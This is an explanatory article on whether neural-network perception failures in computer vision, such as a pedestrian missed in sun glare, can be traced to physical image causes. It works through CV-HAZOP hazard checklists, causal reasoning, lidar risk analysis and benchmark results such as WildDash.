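# Whether deep-learning perception failures can be traced to physical image causes

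## What it means to trace a perception failure to the image

A perception failure is a wrong output from a computer vision system on an image that its specification covers, such as a missed pedestrian or a car reported where there is only a reflection. Most such systems now contain a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its failures are hard to explain because there is usually no faulty line of code to find, but safety engineers need an explanation to choose the right remedy.

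Many perception failures start with physical conditions. Glare, fog, motion blur and objects that hide one another all make images harder to read, and an expert can list them before testing any network. The chemical industry has long drawn up such lists with HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), in which experts apply guidewords such as "no", "more" or "other than" to each parameter of a system to find dangerous deviations. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to computer vision. If every failure came from something in the image, a long enough list would cover everything an engineer needs to test. But one trained network can fail on an image that another handles correctly, so part of the cause must lie in what the network learned.

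A crash in Arizona in November 2023 shows how both answers come up. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), Johna Story, aged 71, had left her vehicle on a highway to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, struck and killed her. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the system's performance degrades significantly in glare, and that in the crashes reviewed the software did not recognise the impaired visibility, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. The summary does not give the network's output for Story, so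 it remains unclear whether the software failed to detect her, detected her too late, or detected her and did not respond.

Suppose a perception network misses a pedestrian when the sun is low. One engineer might attribute the failure to the sun. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) contains a sample entry for such an event, classed as a problem on the physical level: the sun is low over the road, visibility is poor, and a pedestrian ahead is moving from left to right. No field in the entry describes the network. Another engineer might attribute the failure to the network, since a better one would have detected her. Tesla has updated its software for detecting degraded visibility, and its executives said the company had also changed the cameras on older vehicles, which alters the image. By Tesla's own analysis, as NHTSA reports it, the software update might have affected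 three of the nine incidents under review. This is weak evidence that the same glare need not lead to the same result, because it comes from the manufacturer and concerns the component that warns the driver, not the one that detects pedestrians.

### From scene to image to output

Light leaves a source such as the sun, passes through air that may hold fog or dust, bounces off objects, and enters a camera, where a lens focuses it and a sensor turns it into numbers. Zendel and colleagues describe this chain as a flow of information in which some is lost at every step. The result is the image x, a grid of brightness values. Even a small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, can take about 10<sup>739,811</sup> different forms.

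The network computes its output from x by arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to further units. The last units output scores, and the system reports a pedestrian where a score exceeds a threshold. The whole computation is a function f(x; w), where w stands for the weights. In a training run, an optimisation procedure starts from some initial weights and adjusts them step by step until the outputs on example images are mostly right. Two runs on the same data end with different weights because several parts of the process are random. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, names the starting values and the optimisation itself among them.

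A network's output depends on both its weights w and the image x. An engineer who watches one finished network in service sees only the changes caused by the images, because the weights stay fixed. This may be why people so readily blame the sun for failures. A developer who compares this month's network with last month's on a stored set of test images sees only the changes caused by the weights.

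A toy detector, with invented numbers, measures two patterns in the image, the detail of a person's clothing (d) and the person's outline (s), and reports a pedestrian when w₁d + w₂s exceeds 0.5. Low sun washes out the clothing detail but leaves the outline. Two training runs have different learned features, meaning that they rely on different patterns.

| | Clear view (d = 0.9, s = 0.7) | Low sun (d = 0.2, s = 0.7) |
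|---|---|---|
| Run A (w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = 0.1) | 0.79, detects | 0.23, misses |
| Run B (w₁ = 0.2, w₂ = 0.8) | 0.74, detects | 0.60, detects |

Anyone who had tested the two only in clear weather would have thought them equally good.

### The argument for physical causes and the reply

In its strongest form, the case for a purely physical catalogue runs as follows.

1. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so the output depends on the image alone.
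2. The network is right on some images and wrong on this one, so the difference must lie in the images.
3. Whatever an image contains got there by a physical process of light, matter and camera.
4. So every perception failure has a physical cause in the scene or in the making of its image.
5. The physics is the same whichever network receives the image, so experts can list these causes before anyone trains the network.
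6. Therefore a complete list of physical hazards covers every perception failure.

Zendel and colleagues supply much of the material for this argument. They count any circumstance or relation that causes a loss of information as a hazard, and they assign each hazard to the place in the chain where it first occurs. But they do not assert the argument's conclusion. Their model treats the algorithm as a separate source of information loss, and they call their checklist unfinished.

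Someone making this reply can accept premises 1 and 3 and still trace the failure to training. Suppose run A fails on an image and run B succeeds on it. The image is the same, so the difference must lie in the weights, which come from training. This reasoning has the same form as premises 1 and 2. Each argument holds one factor fixed and attributes the failure to the factor that varies, so neither can show that its factor is the only cause.

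Step 6 also does not follow from step 4. According to step 4, whenever a network w fails on an image, some feature of that image makes the difference. Step 6 requires a single list, drawn up before w exists, that contains the relevant feature for every w. Premise 5 is meant to close this gap, but it establishes only that the physics of glare is the same for all networks. The physical differences a network is sensitive to vary with its weights.

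The reply works only if networks actually disagree about the same picture. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports on networks trained to judge whether shapes are the same or different. The researchers ran the training five times from identical starting weights, varying only the grouping and order of the training examples, and tested every run on three sets of pictures of kinds absent from training. In the two configurations that did best overall, some runs reached high accuracy on all three sets, while one run in one configuration and two in the other did substantially worse on all three. If two runs differ in accuracy on the same pictures, the better run must get at least one picture right that the worse run gets wrong, and nothing in the physics of that picture can account for the disagreement.

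Judging shapes is very different from spotting a pedestrian against the sun, and five runs cannot establish how often such splits occur. A single disagreeing pair is enough for the reply's argument, but estimating a rate takes many more runs. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) compares training sets for a small detector over four matched runs and notes that even a unanimous result in a two-sided sign test could not reach p < 0.05, because the smallest possible value with four runs is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

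Defenders of the physical view have a strong case when the image has lost the pedestrian. Suppose glare saturates the sensor so thoroughly that the street produces the same x with or without Story in it. Then f(x; w) is the same in both cases, whatever w is, so it must be wrong in one of them, and retraining cannot help. In Arizona, human drivers had crashed in the glare before the Tesla arrived, which suggests that visibility was very bad, though a driver's eye and a car's camera do not fail at the same point. In images between that extreme and clear daylight, the pedestrian is faint but present, and the outcome can depend on the weights.

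### Three readings of "traced to the image"

Much of the disagreement comes from a phrase that can bear three meanings. To say that an engineer has traced a failure to the image may mean that:

1. the failure occurred on some image;
2. some content of the image exists whose removal ends the failure;
3. an expert could have named that content in physical terms beforehand, whatever the network.

Knowing that a failure occurred on some image does not identify its cause, because every failure of a deterministic program, one that always returns the same output for the same input, occurs on some input. If a payroll program miscalculates the tax of people paid on 29 February, the sensible response is to fix the program, not to list leap days as a hazard and leave it unchanged. Both an excellent network that errs once a year and a broken one that never detects anybody fail on some image.

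The claim that removing some content would end the failure is stronger, and an engineer can test it, but it is easier to satisfy than it looks. If the network finds the pedestrian in any other picture of the same street, changing every pixel that differs between the two pictures necessarily ends the failure. The decisive content may be the glare, or it may be a scatter of small differences that nobody would think to name, as with adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misreads them. The decisive content also depends on the network's weights. In the toy detector, removing the glare ends the failure in run A, but run B did not fail even with the glare.

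A hazard catalogue depends on the third reading. Engineers write it before they test a particular network, so it can include the cause of a failure only if someone could have named that cause without knowing the weights. There are too many possible images to list the bad ones individually, so engineers have to list kinds of content instead. The catalogue is insufficient if even one relevant failure depends on content that only the finished network reveals. Even if experts could have named the content behind every relevant failure, the catalogue is complete only if they actually did so.

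*Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) gives an example that challenges this reading. Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, finds three of the four people in each of several similar pictures, but misses a different person each time. Since the weights never changed, something in the pictures must account for each miss. But a hazard that covers the whole scene, such as dim light, affects all four people alike, so it does not indicate which one the detector will miss. A defender of the catalogue may well find a smaller hazard around each missed person afterwards, but the catalogue requires finding it beforehand. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) warns that failure causes specific to deep learning are not necessarily intuitive for humans. If so, naming them in advance is even harder.

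### Cause as what makes a difference

Both engineers speak of "the cause", and the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed, fits their work well. On this account, X is a cause of Y if changing X, and nothing else that bears on Y, would change Y. Two things can therefore occur together without one causing the other. A falling barometer goes with a coming storm because air pressure drives both, but pushing the needle down by hand brings no storm. Similarly, low sun produces both glare and long shadows. If the shadows make a network miss objects, its misses will go along with glare in records of test drives, but removing only the glare won't reduce them.

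The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for a clean change, or intervention. Applied to glare and detection, they require that:

- the intervention alone sets the amount of glare;
- it does not affect the detection by any route except through the glare;
- nothing that affects the detection by another route brings the intervention about;
- it leaves the other causes of the detection as they were.

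An engineer who drives back to the same spot at noon violates the last of these, because the shadows, the traffic and the pedestrian's position have also changed.

Under these conditions, the effect of a change depends on the background circumstances. The encyclopedia's formula for deterministic cases is Y<sub>do x, B</sub> − Y<sub>do x′, B</sub>, the outcome when an intervention sets X to x minus the outcome when it sets X to x′, both in background circumstances B. Let Y be 1 if the toy detector reports the pedestrian and 0 if it misses her. With run A's weights as the background, adding low sun has an effect of 0 − 1 = −1. With run B's weights, it has an effect of 1 − 1 = 0. Keeping the low-sun image fixed and replacing run A's weights with run B's has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1. The glare and the weights therefore both pass the test for being a cause of run A's miss, and it makes little sense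 to ask which was really responsible.

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "artefacts" to mean systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. One of his examples is lens flare, which requires both a bright light and a lens. He suggests that some of the patterns a network picks up may be artefacts of its own processing, rather than plain facts about the scene or random noise. If so, a list of conditions in the scene would leave out the network's contribution to those patterns.

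The safety standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even though no component has broken, separates the triggering condition in the scene from the functional insufficiency, the weakness in the system that the condition exposes. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives the example of a network that misses a stop sign because of an adversarial patch in the scene. The patch is the triggering condition, and the network's brittleness is the source of the insufficiency. In *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the triggering condition for a missed object includes both the object and anything else that contributes to the miss, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance. This broader definition is useful because recording only "low sun" as the trigger leaves out the person the network missed.

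Even when the trigger of a failure is entirely physical, the remedy is often a change to the system. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a car passing parked vehicles with a pedestrian hidden behind them. The trigger is the pedestrian's presence in the hidden area, and the insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict the behaviour of people it does not see. The paper proposes including hidden areas in the car's model of the world and defining how the car should behave near them.

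Glare and dust are recorded as conditions in the Tesla crashes, but the weakness they exposed is still under investigation. The inquiry covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information on whether the software fails to detect reduced visibility and to alert the driver in time (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

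## Building a hazard catalogue from the physics of image formation

An engineer listing visual hazards from memory will put down glare, fog, rain and darkness, but is less likely to think of a lamp that flickers fifty times a second or air that is clearer than usual. With HAZOP, engineers work through a grid instead, so they have to consider combinations they would not have thought of. Zendel and colleagues compared it with two other standard methods. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident, such as a car hitting the car in front, and work back to the events that together cause it, such as excessive speed and weak braking. In failure modes and effects analysis, they go through the parts of a system and ask how each can fail. The team chose HAZOP because it works for systems that people know little about at the outset, and because the other two methods have no equivalent of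 its guidewords, which prompt ideas.

### A flow of information through seven locations

A HAZOP starts with a model of the system, such as a drawing of the pipes and vessels that carry liquid or gas through a chemical plant. CV-HAZOP models the flow of information along the chain already described, from light source to camera, and then through the algorithm. The algorithm can also lose information, for instance by rounding.

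The team borrowed from established theory to build the model. They took the influences that act on light before it reaches the lens from the rendering equation, which computer graphics uses to simulate a camera in a virtual scene. They took a kind of error that arises in the camera from the sampling theorem. If a striped pattern has fewer than two pixels per repeat, the image shows a coarser pattern that is not in the scene.

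The team then divided the chain into seven locations. The first three are the light sources, the medium that fills the space between things (air, fog, smoke or water), and the object, with its size, colour and surface. Because light may bounce between several objects before it reaches the camera, a fourth location, "objects", covers interactions among them, such as one object hiding another. The camera, which the team calls the observer, is split into two locations, one for its optics and mechanics and one for its electronics. The last location is the algorithm.

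Each location has parameters, the properties that can depart from normal. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, which the analysis produced, light sources have eight: number, position, area, spectrum, texture, intensity, beam and wave properties. The medium has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties (such as polarisation) and particles. The choice of parameters matters because nobody will look for deviations in a property that the model leaves out. Too few parameters will probably leave gaps in the analysis and too many create redundant work, according to Zendel's thesis *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), which collects the main papers on the catalogue.

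Transparency is the easiest parameter to picture, and its effect can be calculated without knowing anything about the vision algorithm. The team defines it as the dimming per unit of distance, for each wavelength. Suppose, for illustration, that a light fog lets through 90% of the light over every 10 metres. After 100 metres, 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, of the light remains. If a pedestrian is 100 metres from a car, the light from its headlamps has to travel 200 metres there and back, so only about 12% gets through the fog.

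The team applied 17 guidewords to these parameters. Seven are standard in every HAZOP: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. The team added five for space, such as "where else" and "close/remote", and five for time, such as "faster/slower" and "temporal periodic" (regular repetition). Each pair counts as one guideword.

### One parameter, row by row

For every combination of parameter and guideword, experts write down what it could mean, its physical consequences, and how those could harm a vision system. In the later version of the procedure, reprinted in Zendel's thesis, they add an example from a particular task, such as face detection or object tracking. Several people work through the grid separately, then compare and discuss their results.

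Below are some of the checklist's rows for particles in the medium, in shortened wording.

| Guideword | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No particles in the medium | Nothing scatters the light | A system that needs particles to show how a fluid flows works badly |
| More | More particles than expected | They scatter light and reduce transparency | Object recognition declines, perhaps severely |
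| More | Larger particles than expected | They look like separate things | The system takes particles for objects |
| Less | Particles smaller than the wavelength of light | The colour of the light changes (Rayleigh scattering) | The system misreads colours |
| As well as | Particles clump together | Clumps can grow to any size | The system takes clumps for real objects |
| Other than | Different particles from those expected | The scene does not look as anticipated | Features that someone configured in advance lead to a wrong reading |
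| Close | Particles very near the camera | One particle can cover much of the scene | The system confuses it with a real object |
| Faster | Particles move faster than expected | Motion blur | Blurred particles hide parts of the scene |
| Slower | Particles move more slowly than expected | Their outlines stay sharp | Averaging over time no longer removes them |

A driver would recognise most of these hazards as snow, spray, fog or dust. The guideword "more" has produced two hazards, because one expert may think of the number of particles and another of their size. "Faster" and "slower" are both bad, since fast snow smears across the picture and slow snow stays sharp enough to leave artefacts. The list is for vision systems in general, so it includes a "no" row that will seem irrelevant to anyone building a car but matters to someone who films smoke to study how air moves.

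An optics textbook supports the first entries in each row, but the hazard column also requires some idea of what the algorithm does with the image. Zendel and colleagues treat a consequence as neither harmful nor helpful in itself, and a hazard as an actual loss of performance. Elsewhere in the checklist, many light sources produce too few shadows, which can confuse algorithms that use shadows. A few rows later, few light sources produce too many shadows, which can also confuse algorithms. Both entries are reasonable, but they apply to different algorithms.

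### How many hazards the list contains

The seven locations have 52 parameters in total, which gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. Working through them took a year, with at least three authors on each location, and produced 947 entries that the team considers unique and meaningful. The total exceeds 884 because some combinations have several meanings, although others have none. For example, "close" and "remote" do not apply to the properties of the camera's electronics.

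Zendel's thesis gives a total of 1,470 entries for the published checklist, whereas the team's figure is 947. The two figures probably count different things. The checklist has 1,470 rows, numbered 0 to 1469, but many only refer to another row, leave the hazard column blank or contain the single word "MISSING". Of the 38 rows on particles, 22 (58%) name a hazard in their own words, 11 refer to another row and 5 name none. If 947 counts only rows that name their own hazard, the share for the whole checklist would be 64%, which is a rough match but rests on a single parameter. Growth after 2015 cannot fully explain the difference, because by 2017 the team was citing rows numbered above 1,100 while still giving the total as 947. If the larger figure does count rows, quoting it as the number of known hazards overstates that number by about half.

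To apply the list to a particular system, users first state what the system is for and where it has to work. They then go through the 947 entries and keep those that apply, rewording any that are too general. Zendel calls this step concretisation. Zendel and colleagues tried it on stereo vision, which measures distance by finding the same point in the pictures from two cameras. Six experts, some of them new to the list, judged 289 entries relevant, 552 not applicable and 106 impossible to determine.

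The list lost 58% of its entries, partly because the team defined the task narrowly. They assumed greyscale images and perfectly synchronised cameras, and they ignored earlier frames, which removes many timing hazards. A task that used a colour camera to follow traffic over several seconds would keep more of the list. The experts could not settle the 106 undeterminable entries from the existing test images alone and needed more background knowledge. A dark picture, for instance, may come from a weak lamp or a short exposure, which have separate rows in the checklist.

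### Attributing a hazard to where it first occurs

The team classified each hazard by where it first occurs. Every hazard ends in a wrong output, so sorting them by where they show up would have put them all under the algorithm.

If a lamp is brighter than expected, the surface reflects more light than usual, the sensor reaches its maximum value, and the algorithm finds no detail in the resulting white patch. This hazard is listed under light sources, with the guideword "more" and the parameter intensity. However, the information is lost only in the sensor, which can no longer tell bright from brighter, and a shorter exposure might have saved it. "First occurred" therefore has to mean the first departure from normal, which can come before the information is lost. The rule puts each hazard in one place in the catalogue and directs the engineer to where the problem began.

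The rule also favours physical explanations, because the algorithm comes last in the chain and counts as the origin of a hazard only if everything before it was as expected. The rule is meant to help find hazards, not to settle what caused a given failure. An engineer who applies it to failures will attribute a missed pedestrian to the sun whenever the sun was low, without examining the network.

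The rule works well when a programmer has designed the algorithm by hand. A simple stereo matcher takes a small patch of the left image, slides it along the right image and keeps the shift d, in pixels, that gives the smallest difference:

S(d) = Σ |L(x) − R(x − d)|

Stereo matching compares a patch of the left image with patches of the right image shifted by d pixels, and S(d) measures the total difference in brightness at each shift. The distance to the object is then fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. The method assumes that only the correct shift gives a good match. On a blank wall, S(d) is zero for every shift. On a fence whose posts repeat every 12 pixels, shifts of 18 and 42 match as well as the true shift of 30. With f = 700 and B = 0.5 metres, the fence could be 19.4, 8.3 or 11.7 metres away.

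Both failures follow from the formula, so an expert can predict them before anyone runs the program. The checklist has rows for objects without texture and for periodic texture. The team tested six stereo algorithms and found more errors in areas that experts had marked as hazardous. Zendel and colleagues cite an older observation by Bowyer and Phillips that sophisticated mathematics in computer vision brings specific assumptions about the application, and that the output goes wrong where those assumptions do not hold. The algorithm still matters a little, because a larger patch that includes the end of the fence may find the right match.

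In a hand-designed algorithm, the designer can state the expectation that guidewords refer to, but in a learned one it comes from the training images and the weights. Some rows in the checklist already show this, even though the experts filed them under light or the medium. In one row, a medium filters the light and skews the colours, and the hazard is failed detection, "since training data was obtained under unfiltered light". If the developers had collected their training images in that filtered light, unfiltered light would have been the departure from normal, though the physics would be the same. In another row, algorithms trained for one medium make errors in a different one.

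A learned system can also fail where no information is lost. For example, the list includes an object whose texture appears inverted, like a photographic negative. Subtracting every brightness value in an 8-bit negative from 255 restores the original, so the negative contains the same information, but a network trained only on positives may still fail on it. The list also includes a medium that is clearer than expected, because the extra contrast could cause mismatches even though the camera receives more information about the scene.

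The model also has only one input, the scene in front of the camera. A trained network depends as well on pictures that other cameras took in other places, weather and light. The checklist has rows on training under the algorithm location, but the chain that the experts followed from light source to output does not include the history of those pictures.

Defenders of the catalogue can answer some of this criticism. Guidewords come in opposites, so the list can include both "more" and "less" contrast without anyone knowing which will cause problems for a given network. Nor does anyone need the network's weights to list "skewed colours". This defence holds for any property among the 52 parameters, but a list of deviations in every direction gives an engineer little information about which ones will cause problems for her network.

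### An exhaustive checklist that is not final

In their introduction, Zendel and colleagues write of "creating an exhaustive checklist" for ensuring that a test set includes every relevant hazard. In their conclusion, they write that the checklist "is not considered final" and that they expect to update it with lessons from evaluations, testing and systems already in operation.

The statements can both be true if "exhaustive" refers to the grid. The experts went through all 884 combinations, and the published list marks rows where they found nothing as "MISSING", for example the position of a light source with the guideword "spatial periodic". This is an advantage over a list made from memory, where such gaps would be invisible. But if the team had overlooked a parameter, no empty row would reveal it. By planning to learn from systems in operation, the team in effect admits that some hazards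 will become known only after a failure. Zendel's thesis similarly concedes that test data can never fully match the open world in which autonomous systems operate, so no definitive test set exists.

### Adding lidar

In 2023, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues extended their analysis to lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Many engineers add lidar to a car hoping it will work where the camera does not, but both sensors depend on light, so the same conditions might cause both to fail. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* examines this possibility.

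They kept the model and changed it in two places. Because lidar emits its own light, they split light sources into two locations, one for outside sources such as the sun and one for the laser emitter. They also added two parameters to the receiver, for joining single distance measurements into one sweep and several sweeps into one map. Five experts then produced 136 lidar entries, each linked to an existing entry in the stereo vision list. For example, a very bright light source overexposes an object in the camera images and saturates the lidar sensor. A highly transparent object is invisible to stereo cameras, while the lidar measures whatever is behind it. Starting from the camera list is a good way to find hazards that the sensors share, but it is less suited to finding those that only lidar has. At least one lidar-only hazard did come up, in which retro-reflectors, the material on road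 signs that sends light straight back, can surround an object with false copies in the data.

The team tested the idea on A2D2, a public set of driving recordings from Audi. Image classifiers searched about 41,000 camera frames for three hazards and flagged 3,455. People then inspected the lidar data for each flagged frame.

| Hazard in the camera image | Flagged frames | Lidar data unaffected | Slightly degraded | Strongly degraded |
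|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 |
| Particles | 639 | 197 | 245 | 181 |
| Underexposure | 125 | 42 | 38 | 14 |

In the remaining 48 frames, the classifier had been wrong about the camera image. Particles, many of them water that cars threw up on wet motorways, degraded the lidar data in two thirds of the frames flagged for them. Overexposure did so in fewer than one in ten of the frames flagged for it. Much of the overexposed area was bright sky, which gives no lidar return anyway. The figures don't measure how often lidar fails while the camera works, because the search started from the camera images. A2D2's makers had also filtered the lidar data before release, and all the recordings come from well-lit daytime scenes.

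Zendel, Huemer and their co-authors use "hazard" here in the sense of ISO 21448, to mean an insufficiency in the performance of a system's electronic elements. Yet their entries name conditions outside the sensor, such as a bright lamp or a pane of glass. Under ISO 21448 those are triggering conditions, and how much harm they do depends on the sensor exposed to them.

In laboratory tests, the same team placed objects about 2.5 metres from a low-cost automotive lidar and compared the results with those from a plain surface. Of the points measured in the direction of a glass pitcher, 99% lay away from its surface, with an average error of 1.7 metres, because the sensor measured the wall behind it. An empty acrylic stand gave almost no points on its surface, but the sensor measured it well with a sheet of paper inside. An array of infrared lamps, with more than four times the laser's power at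 the same wavelength, had no noticeable effect when it shone on the target, but gaps appeared in the data when the lamps faced the sensor directly.

The most awkward result for a catalogue came from two black surfaces that look very similar, one coated with an extremely dark matte paint and the other with ordinary acrylic spray. Both belong in the row for objects that reflect very little light, where the predicted hazard is that the object returns no signal and so becomes invisible. Neither disappeared, and when they faced the sensor squarely, both returned as many points as the plain surface. The sprayed surface appeared in the right place, but the painted one appeared 2.2 centimetres from its true position, and 91% of its points were outliers. At an angle of 45 degrees, 53% of the sprayed surface's points were outliers too.

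## Assigning test failures to catalogue entries

A catalogue row such as "more particles than expected" implies that vision systems will do worse in fog or snow. To check this on a particular system, people first label each test image with the hazards they see in it. Engineers then run the system on all the images and, for each hazard, compare its error rates on images with and without that label. If a detector misses 30 of 100 pedestrians in images labelled for glare and 20 of 100 in the rest, glare is associated with 10 extra misses per hundred pedestrians.

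A higher miss rate in glare doesn't show whether glare caused a particular miss. The detector missed 30 of the 100 pedestrians in glare, but at its usual rate it would have missed 20 of them anyway, and the records don't show which 20. If glare never helps the detector, and the images with and without glare are otherwise alike, the chance that glare made the difference in a randomly chosen miss is (30 − 20)/30, or one third. An engineer who files all 30 misses under glare therefore misfiles about two in three.

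### Errors inside and outside the marked areas

Zendel and colleagues made this comparison for stereo vision in 2015, using the 289 hazards that their experts had judged relevant. The experts searched three public test sets, two of indoor scenes from Middlebury and one of streets filmed from a car, called KITTI. They outlined at least one example of each hazard that appeared in a set, marking 236 areas in all. The team then ran six hand-designed stereo algorithms and counted a pixel as wrong if the algorithm's estimate of its shift d was missing or more than 2 pixels from the true value.

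A marked area might have many errors simply because the whole image is hard, or because small areas behave differently from large ones. To rule this out, the team counted errors under four masks, which select the pixels to include:

- shape: the area inside the expert's outline;
- box: a rectangle of the same size, centred on the same spot;
- rand: a rectangle of that size at a random place in the image;
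- all: the whole image, except a strip at the left edge.

Errors under rand were close to those under all, and errors under box were close to those under shape. The difficulty therefore lay in the marked areas themselves, not in the choice of images or the size of the areas. The ratios below are the error rate inside the outlines divided by the error rate for whole images. SAD is the simple patch matcher from the previous section, and the other five are alternative ways of finding the matching shift.

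| Algorithm | KITTI | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.17 | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| CEN | 1.68 | 1.83 | 1.58 |
| SGBM | 1.84 | 1.95 | 1.67 |
| CVF | 1.29 | 1.60 | 1.76 |
| PM | 2.23 | 1.49 | 1.65 |
| SCAA | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.97 |

All 18 ratios exceed 1. By the same calculation as for glare, about 55% of the wrong pixels inside the outlines are beyond what the usual error rate would produce at the highest ratio, 2.23, and about 5% are at the lowest, 1.05. These shares are probably too low, because the whole-image figures include the outlined areas and other hazards that nobody outlined.

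The KITTI results vary most. KITTI's true distances come from a laser scanner, and reflective, transparent and very dark objects disturb the laser as well as the stereo algorithms. KITTI has true distances for 46% of pixels overall but only 37% of those inside the outlines. The other pixels are not counted, and they may well be the hardest ones.

A 2017 journal version, reprinted in Zendel's thesis, repeated the analysis with 100 random placements of each rectangle and added a significance test. The test takes the difference between the error rates under two masks for each image pair and checks whether these differences lean one way more than chance would explain. Five of the six algorithms did significantly worse inside the outlines than over whole images. The sixth, SCAA, did not, although it had the highest ratio of the six on Middlebury 2014. All six faced the same marked areas, so a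 hazard's effect may depend on the algorithm even when the algorithm is untrained. This evidence is weak, because a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. Pooling all six algorithms into one test gave a much stronger result, but results from algorithms run on the same images are not independent samples.

Each set had an average of 1.4 marked areas per hazard, too few for the team to test hazards individually. The experiment therefore supports the list as a whole, but not any particular entry.

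In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues repeated the exercise with nine algorithms and concluded that "hazard frames correlate with difficult frames". One of the nine, MC-CNN, relies on a trained neural network. Because analysts can interpret the same general entry in considerably different ways, the team rewrote the stereo entries as 117 precise descriptions and told analysts how to choose an image for each, according to Zendel's thesis. The affected area had to be large enough to matter, for example 1/64 of the image, and analysts preferred images with a single hazard. If there were none, they chose the image that showed the hazard most strongly. This rule makes an effect easier to find, so the result may not hold for milder cases.

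### Ten hazard clusters for road scenes

In *WildDash* (2018), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues built a test set with hazard labels to test trained networks on semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a class such as road, car or person. One of their stated aims was "backtracking of failed tests to visual risk factors".

WildDash starts from the CV-HAZOP list, drops most hazards that involve time because the task uses single images, and rewords the rest. It groups the hazards into ten clusters because some had too few images to measure separately, and a visible effect often could not be attributed to one cause. Each frame has a severity of "none", "low" or "high" for each cluster, where "high" means that the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image, or the appearance of people or vehicles. The frames come from dashcam videos on YouTube. The benchmark has only 141 ordinary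 frames, plus 15 outside the task's specification, such as a picture of an aquarium, to test whether a system detects that it cannot handle them.

The usual score for this task is intersection over union. For each class, it is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotators assigned to the class, divided by the number that either assigned to it. The network's overall score is the average over all classes. The results below are for a network that the team trained on 18,000 street images from Mapillary Vistas, a public collection.

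| Cluster | Contents | None | Low | High | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Motion, poor focus, compression | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Coverage | Road covered or changed in appearance | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 |
| Distortion | Lens effects, such as wide angle | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 |
| Hood | The car's own bonnet in view | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
| Occlusion | Objects partly hidden or cut off | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 |
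| Overexposure | Glare, halos, overexposed areas | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | Twilight, night | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Particles | Fog, rain, snow | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |
| Windscreen | Smudges, raindrops, reflections | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 |
| Variations | Uncommon versions of a class | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 |

The last column is meant to show how much of its score the network loses to each hazard. Let N, L and H be the scores for "none", "low" and "high". The paper prints the formula as 1 − min(L, N)/max(L, H). For scores of N = 0.5, L = 0.4 and H = 0.3, this gives 1 − 0.4/0.4 = 0, as if the hazard did no harm. N and H appear to have changed places. WildDash's public leaderboard gives a version that works:

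impact = min(L, H)/max(N, L) − 1

With the same scores, the impact is 0.3/0.5 − 1 = −0.4, a loss of 40%. The 2018 results fit this version with the sign reversed; for example, overexposure gives 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47. L appears on both sides because the team considered mild cases borderline between harmful and harmless.

The formula is biased towards finding harm. Since min(L, H) is at most L and max(N, L) is at least L, their ratio cannot exceed 1. The leaderboard's rules count positive impacts as zero, but the formula cannot produce any. Frames with severe blur scored better than frames without blur (32.8 against 31.0), yet blur has an impact of 0.08 because the formula uses the lower score of the mildly blurred frames. Frames with occlusion scored better than frames without it at both severities, yet occlusion has an impact of 0.05. Even if a hazard had no effect, the three scores would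 differ by chance, and only one of their six possible orders (N lowest, then L, then H) gives an impact of zero.

### Telling hazards from chance

The ten-cluster scheme therefore needed more images and a test for chance. Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022) provided both in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. Their WildDash 2 dataset has 5,032 frames, and they used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the scores of two groups of images together and checks whether one group tends to rank lower. They counted a difference as significant when its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the label had no effect, was below 0.05.

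The team tested a network trained only on Mapillary Vistas, then fine-tuned it by continuing training from its existing weights on 3,618 new frames from WildDash 2 and as many from Mapillary Vistas. They tested both versions on the same benchmark frames, which they had kept out of training. The score, panoptic quality, also reflects whether the network separates one car or person from the next.

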